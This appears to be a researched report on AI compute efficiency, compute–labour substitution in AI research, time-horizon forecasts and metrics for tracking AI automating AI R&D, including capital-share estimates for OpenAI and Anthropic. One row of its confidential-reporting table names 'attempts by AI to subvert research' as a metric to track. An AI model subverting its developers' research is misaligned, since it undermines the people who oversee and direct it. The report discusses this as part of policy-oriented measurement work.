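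Better data may explain another large part of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds it hard to explain such a gain by changes in design alone. Distillation, or training on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, though the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so the full saving is smaller than it appears.

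| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, overall judgment | 20× | 2–200× |

These differences matter for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites rates from threefold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, training it two years from now would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the threefold rate, or about $1.6 million of H100 time at $2 an hour and 40% utilization. At the 60-fold rate, it would take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $4,000, and a legal threshold based on compute would be useless.

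### Whether compute limits research

AI research needs people to think of ideas and chips to test them. If extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, research could speed up enormously once AI systems can do the researchers' work. If they can't, a fixed supply of chips would hold it back. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labor^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

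Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, compute^γ × labor^(1−γ).

Suppose compute and labor have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and labor increases 100-fold. Research effort then rises 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of additional labor could raise it beyond double. But the increase can still be large when compute and labor are complements. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that unlimited AI labor would speed up progress about 30-fold in a case equivalent to a σ of 0.83.

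Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and took the data from several sources:

- headcounts from the data firm PitchBook, which include staff who do no research;
- wages from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports;
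- compute prices from GPU rental rates, with guesses about which chips each company used;
- training compute from Epoch AI's database of models;
- research compute, which they assumed to be one third of training compute for every company and year.

They then measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

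The versions disagree because computing operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the largest scale became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If operations matter, that share grew while compute was getting cheaper, as it would if compute and people were substitutes. If large experiments matter, the share grew while compute was getting more expensive, which suggests companies couldn't replace it with people.

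| Data used | σ with compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results, but the last row is an exception. Its σ of 0.89 is below 1, so changing only how they calculate compute prices removes the evidence that compute and labor are substitutes.

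The estimate near zero is also weak. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of large experiments every year, so the data contain no real variation in that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the close fit. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

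The assumed ratio is far too low for OpenAI in 2024, when final training runs cost about $480 million and other R&D compute about $4.5 billion. A ratio of one third would put other R&D compute at $160 million, which is too low by a factor of almost 30. If that factor were the same for every year and company, the error wouldn't affect σ, because σ depends only on relative changes. But if the factor grew tenfold while wages rose 100-fold relative to compute prices, the compute version would underestimate σ by 0.5.

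A theoretical objection to treating compute as fixed is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. AI research could then accelerate even if compute and labor were complements. This argument works if researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size, but not if useful experiments must always be as large as the newest models, because those models also grow.

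Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used OpenAI's estimated growth to ask a related question: how much does software efficiency improve when research effort doubles? They call this the returns to research. Returns of 1 mean that efficiency also doubles. Above 1, AI systems that do research could keep speeding up their own improvement, if chips don't hold them back. With continuous growth rates, the calculation is:

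1. OpenAI's compute spending grew at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year, and its staff at 0.85, or 2.3-fold.
2. Compute made up about two thirds of research spending, so total research inputs grew at (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) = 1.15.
3. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year is a rate of 1.1, and 1.1 ÷ 1.15 gives returns of 0.96.
4. If chips are fixed and σ is 1, only labor's one-third share counts, which lowers the result to 0.32.

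Small changes to the inputs can move the 0.96 result above the critical value of 1. A different estimate puts OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6-fold a year, which would raise the returns to 1.07. With Epoch AI's guess of tenfold algorithmic progress, the returns would be 2.0. The lower result, 0.32, is more robust, because it would exceed 1 only if algorithmic progress were faster than about 30-fold a year. But it depends on the assumption that σ is 1, which the data can't confirm.

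The production function also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Phil Trammell argues in a report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* that the difficulty of dividing and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could slow progress even after AI has automated research.

### What slower compute growth would do

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the two growth rates are proportional. They assume that time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms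 improve only as fast as companies can run experiments. This leads to a simple forecast:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute growth slowed from fourfold a year to twofold, the growth rate would halve, and time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods were nearly the same. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. But the rise leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are too few for a firm conclusion.

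They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If a model had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay would be seven years. If the leveling off is real, the delays would be longer. The projected dates depend on the 2019–2025 trend, so the delays are more informative than the dates.

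The model leaves out human researchers, but including them changes little. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They seem to have swapped the shares of compute and labor, since they give labor the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill give compute. At OpenAI's spending growth of 3.7-fold a year, the reduction is between 42% and 47% whichever way the shares are assigned. The model also leaves out AI systems that do research, which is a more serious limitation. In its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects automated research to speed up progress and more investment in algorithms to partly offset any compute slowdown.

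Spending growth has not yet slowed at Anthropic, where spending has been growing fourfold a year, or at OpenAI, where it has been growing threefold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth may still slow because larger investments take longer to carry out. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but investments of about $300 billion require the industry to build new chip factories, which takes four to five years.

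Spending is also an imperfect measure of R&D compute, which is the model's input. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose 4.8-fold in a year, but perhaps only 3.2-fold to 3.6-fold without the extra cost of short-term contracts. Using the higher figure would make the forecast growth rate of time horizons 22% to 35% too high. Total spending also covers compute used for purposes other than R&D. OpenAI's total compute spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, but its R&D compute rose only 1.6-fold according to press-based estimates, while the audited accounts suggest at least 2.1-fold. If the lowest figure is right, the slowdown in research compute might already have begun.

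### How errors affect trends

A threefold error in a compute estimate can be harmless or ruin a result, depending on whether the error changes over time. In this example, true compute grows fivefold a year. One set of estimates is always three times the true value. The other is correct in 2022 but gradually falls behind, reaching a third of the true value by 2026.

| Year | True compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Always 3× too high | Increasingly too low |
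|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 25 | 75 | 14 |
| 2025 | 125 | 375 | 55 |
| 2026 | 625 | 1,875 | 208 |
| Yearly growth | 5× | 5× | 3.8× |

The constant error does not affect the estimated growth rate. The changing error is a realistic risk, because outsiders may miss the growing use of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. It would also make algorithmic progress look too fast, since new models would seem to need less compute than they did. A true rate of threefold a year would appear as 3.9-fold. The same error would matter much less if it were spread over ten years instead of four.

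Random errors, by contrast, make a chart of compute over time noisier without biasing its trend. But they do cause a bias when researchers use estimated compute to predict performance. Suppose two models were each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 40 points, and two others were each trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 60. The true slope is 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If researchers estimate one model in each pair at three times its true compute and the other at a third, the best-fitting line has a slope of only 8.1. The errors spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores, which flattens the line.

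The flattening is worse when the models are closer in size. If the larger pair had used only 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 50, the fitted slope would be 5.2. In the earlier example of a 12-point rise in scores, true algorithmic progress was about threefold a year, but a slope of 8.1 would give an estimate of sixfold, and a slope of 5.2 would give 39-fold. Random errors alone could therefore produce much of the range in the published estimates. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the slope only on models whose developers disclosed their compute. This also excludes the figures that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores.

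Current estimates are good enough to show that training compute has grown several-fold a year, because a threefold error is small beside growth of many thousandfold over a decade. They are also good enough to conclude that algorithmic progress has been substantial, but not to tell whether it has been threefold or tenfold a year. Errors in the growth rate affect long-range forecasts much more than errors in the starting level. In METR's example, going from a time horizon of 39 minutes to one month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If the estimated starting level were three times too high, the one-month horizon would arrive less than a year later than forecast, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would arrive 4.8 years later.

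The present uncertainty weakens estimates of the elasticity of substitution more than any other result, because they depend on changes in research compute that outsiders have mostly had to assume. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. The largest tests would need enough chips for a frontier training run, so few organizations besides the AI companies could run them.

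## Whether outside data can show AI automating AI research

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how much research AI systems do themselves. Companies publish some figures on this, mostly about code. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through its model Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. But research also includes choosing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results, so the increase in code doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in progress.

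*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would give a fuller picture. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily research work, and four from a company's budgets, staffing and policies. Companies would have to collect most of them. The paper suggests that outsiders start with two, the number of researchers and the distribution of compute use.

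The March 2026 paper doesn't suggest that outsiders estimate capital share, the part of R&D spending that goes to compute. Outsiders can now attempt that metric too, because OpenAI's audited accounts reached the press in June and Anthropic's accounts became public in the fall.

### Researcher headcount

The headcount metric covers the number and seniority of AI researchers on each of a company's teams, and how much their performance varies. It leaves out business staff and people who build products on existing models. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring performance by completed goals, code contributions, salaries or the compute each researcher controls.

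In the simplest case, automation reduces headcount because a few researchers with AI tools can do the work of many. It could also widen the performance gap between researchers who use the tools well and those who don't. Companies could easily report headcount, since they already keep records of roles and pay. Performance is harder to measure because completed goals may not reflect the most important research, credit for joint work is hard to divide, and a long unproductive period can precede a breakthrough.

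Automation could also raise headcount. Suppose AI tools double what each researcher can do. A company that then wants 1.5 times as much research needs 25% fewer researchers, but one that wants three times as much needs 50% more. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, because they will still do the tasks that limit everything else, such as setting the direction of research.

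Anthropic's total headcount grew 5.6-fold in the 21 months to September 2026, while its staff increasingly used coding agents. That growth doesn't rule out a great deal of automation. A fall in headcount wouldn't prove automation, because companies also lay off researchers when they run short of money or abandon a line of research.

Outsiders don't have the breakdown by team and role that the metric requires. Estimates of how many researchers OpenAI employs can differ tenfold depending on who counts as a researcher, which is enough to hide almost any effect of automation. Outsiders can sometimes calculate average pay from company accounts, but not how pay or compute varies between researchers.

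### The distribution of compute use

The second metric is how a company's FLOP are divided among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference by coding and research agents, and inference for customers. If AI takes over research work, internal inference should grow. But a growing company uses more compute for everything, so Chan and colleagues recommend comparing internal inference with inference for customers. If internal inference grows from 1 unit to 4 while inference for customers grows from 20 to 40, the ratio rises from 5% to 10%, which business growth alone wouldn't explain.

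The ratio can change for reasons unrelated to automation. A company short of chips may move some from research to serving paying customers, and investors may press it to do so. More efficient models let agents do the same work with less compute, which would hide automation.

Models generate text for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and companies may count this generation as either internal inference or training. A company that counts it as internal inference will appear more automated than one that counts it as training, even if both work in the same way.

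Chan and colleagues think companies could produce these figures without much difficulty, since they already track compute closely to control costs and to reserve hardware for large runs. The companies would mainly need to sort this compute into categories. One program could label the jobs that staff submit to a computing cluster, and another could label the logs of internal agents.

Public data are much coarser. The paper cites Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending as an example of what outsiders can work out. That estimate gives separate dollar figures for training, research and inference, but none for internal agents.

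Outsiders can't infer agent use from changes in the total, either. The two estimates of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, one from press reports and one from its payments to Microsoft, differ by $2.7 billion. The higher of the two minimum estimates for OpenAI researchers' use of agents in August 2026 was $760 million a year at list prices. If that use quadrupled, the increase would still be smaller than the difference between the two R&D compute estimates.

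### Capital share

Chan and colleagues define the third metric as follows:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending

Total spending includes staff, compute and other costs. If AI does work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly feasible because companies already record the necessary figures for budgets and taxes, and tax rules provide a common definition of R&D.

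Capital share also rises when companies train larger models, waste compute or pay more for chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports a projection that OpenAI will spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. If the research part of that spending grows faster than payroll, OpenAI's capital share will rise whether or not AI does any research. If Anthropic used any of its expensive short-term compute for research, that raised its capital share without replacing any researchers.

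Cheaper chips raise compute's share of spending if compute and labor are substitutes and lower it if they are complements. The available estimates of the elasticity of substitution don't show which case applies.

### OpenAI's capital share in 2025

An outsider can make a first estimate for OpenAI in three steps:

1. According to the audited accounts that Zitron obtained, OpenAI's R&D expense was $19.18 billion. The Financial Times confirmed the figures with people familiar with them, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports.
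2. R&D compute was about $8 billion, if it was roughly half of OpenAI's cloud spending, as Epoch AI believes.
3. The capital share was 8 ÷ 19.18, or 42%.

This estimate is probably too low. If the $10.59 billion of R&D payments to Microsoft were all for compute, the capital share was at least 55%.

Pay in shares makes the result harder to interpret because it counts as a staff cost but can grow with the company's valuation even if nobody's work changes. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at about $8 billion without non-cash items, which include stock pay and computing credits from Microsoft. The operating loss in the accounts was $20.9 billion. If the two figures measure the same kind of loss, non-cash items came to about $13 billion across the company. Removing researchers' stock pay would raise the capital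 share, but removing the computing credits could lower it, because those credits paid for compute.

Data costs are also hard to classify. AI companies license text and pay experts to write and grade training examples. Chan and colleagues' formula includes this spending in the total but counts it as neither compute nor labor. An analyst could instead count data as capital, because a company can reuse it, or count the experts' fees as labor.

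The table shows how these choices affect the result if OpenAI's R&D expense included $5 billion of stock pay and $1 billion of data costs. Both figures are hypothetical.

| Treatment of R&D expense | Share with $8 billion of compute | Share with $10.59 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 42% | 55% |
| Data costs removed | 44% | 58% |
| Data costs counted as capital | 47% | 60% |
| Stock pay removed | 56% | 75% |
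| Stock pay removed, data costs counted as capital | 63% | 82% |

A consistent method could still reveal a trend in the capital share, even if its level is uncertain. But the data for OpenAI don't yet show whether the share rose or fell. OpenAI's R&D expense in 2024 was $7.81 billion. The capital share that year was 64% if R&D compute cost $5 billion, as Epoch AI estimated, or 51% if it cost $4 billion, the lower estimate. Depending on which figures are right, the share could have fallen from 64% to 42% in 2025 or risen from 51% to at least 55%.

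### Capital share at other companies

The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai contain the costs needed for a similar calculation. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute, $48 million on staff and $86 million on other items, excluding inference, in the first nine months of 2025. If all the staff and other costs were for R&D, its capital share was 51%. The same calculation gives 60% for Z.ai in the first half of the year. Both shares would be higher if some of those costs were not for R&D.

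Both results are above the 42% estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI's much higher pay is a more likely explanation for the difference than the Chinese companies having automated more of their research.

R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D expense at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's compute bill went to something other than serving customers. If all of that was for R&D, capital's share of R&D expense was at least 61%.

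Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute. If all of the $2.9 billion had gone to R&D, the capital share would have been 59%. The share was probably higher, since some of that money must have gone to sales and administration, but the projection behind the figures may have left out stock pay, which would lower the share. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's capital share rose or fell between the two periods.

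### Telling the causes apart

Chan and colleagues recommend combining capital share with the distribution of compute use, so analysts can distinguish spending on agents from spending on training. The following example shows why. A company starts with a $10 billion R&D budget, and its capital share rises for one of four reasons. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Training and experiments | Agents | Staff and other | Capital share | Agents' share of compute |
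|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 60% | 10% |
| Larger training runs | 8.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 69% | 7% |
| Chips cost 50% more | 8.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 69% | 10% |
| Agents replace staff | 5.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 69% | 22% |
| Agents make research cheaper, and the company expands | 10.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 69% | 22% |

Capital share is 69% in all four cases, so it can't identify the cause. Staff costs can't either, because they fall in one of the cases with automation and rise in the other. Only the agents' share of compute distinguishes automation from larger runs and more expensive chips, and it is the one column outsiders can't fill in.

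Even complete data could be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. AI might do nearly every research task while people still had to choose the direction, and that one task would limit the pace. Chan and colleagues point out that once AI could also choose the direction, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics hardly changed.

### What outsiders cannot see

The most direct evidence of automation would be a change in how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose software that would measure this by classifying the activity on a researcher's screen. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and it wouldn't show whether an hour of reviewing was harder than an hour of coding. OpenAI and Anthropic have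 published how long their agents run, but those figures don't show which tasks people have stopped doing.

Outsiders also can't test the models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's staff may have had access to GPT-6 Astra from late July 2026, before its public release, which is how Willison explains the jump in their use of agents. Public benchmark scores can therefore lag behind the abilities of the models that companies use for research.

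Agents also use compute for the experiments they run, possibly much more than they use for inference. Suppose an agent uses $100 of inference to plan and start an experiment that takes 1,000 chip-hours at $2 each. Of the $2,100 total, 95% would count as experiments and 5% as internal inference. The experiment would look the same in the accounts if a person had started it. To measure this kind of automation, a company would have to record who or what started each job.

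### Confidential reports and audits

Companies could give governments or auditors figures that they don't want to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. The table compares their recommendations for six of the metrics.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Recommended for outside estimates | Recommended for confidential reports |
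|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Yes | No |
| Distribution of compute use | High | Yes | Yes |
| Capital share | Moderate | No | Yes |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | High | No | Yes |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | No | Yes |
| Researchers' use of time | Low to moderate | No | No |

Publishing how a company divides its compute could show competitors how large its resources are and how productively it uses them, which is a serious objection to disclosure. Many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. The objection is weaker for capital share, which shows how a budget is structured but reveals no techniques. Anthropic has also had to publish much of the information needed to calculate it.

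Industry totals would give limited protection to each company's figures if only a few companies reported. With two large companies, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. An average capital share would reveal less about each company's size, but it could hide a sharp change at one of them.

Capital share is the easiest of these metrics to report, but also the most ambiguous. A company's finance department already has the numbers, so reporting them would take little extra work. To report compute use, the company has to build a system that classifies its computing jobs, and to report researchers' time, it needs new software and its employees' consent to being monitored.

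Confidential figures aren't necessarily accurate. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention, and suggest that independent organizations check the results or collect the data themselves. An auditor with access to job records could test whether a company had classified its agents' work correctly, then give the government only the totals, though researchers outside the government would still have to trust the auditor. An audited report would probably be more useful than one the company wrote alone, because the totals depend heavily on how the work is classified.

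### What laws and company policies require

Chan and colleagues discuss two relevant laws, neither of which appears to require companies to report any of the three metrics. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of some models disclose training compute, but that figure can leave out exploratory research and failed experiments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which they can do without giving any numbers on staff or compute.

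Securities law has so far produced more data, although its purpose is to protect investors. Anthropic's registration filing disclosed its R&D expense, compute bill and total headcount. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law. A public version of that filing would replace leaked figures with official ones and could show how much of OpenAI's R&D expense was stock pay.

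Outsiders would find it hard to check whether companies have reached the thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If algorithmic progress is normally threefold a year, twice that pace would be ninefold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates for recent years. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Outsiders can't judge that from spending or headcount, but OpenAI could ask its researchers.
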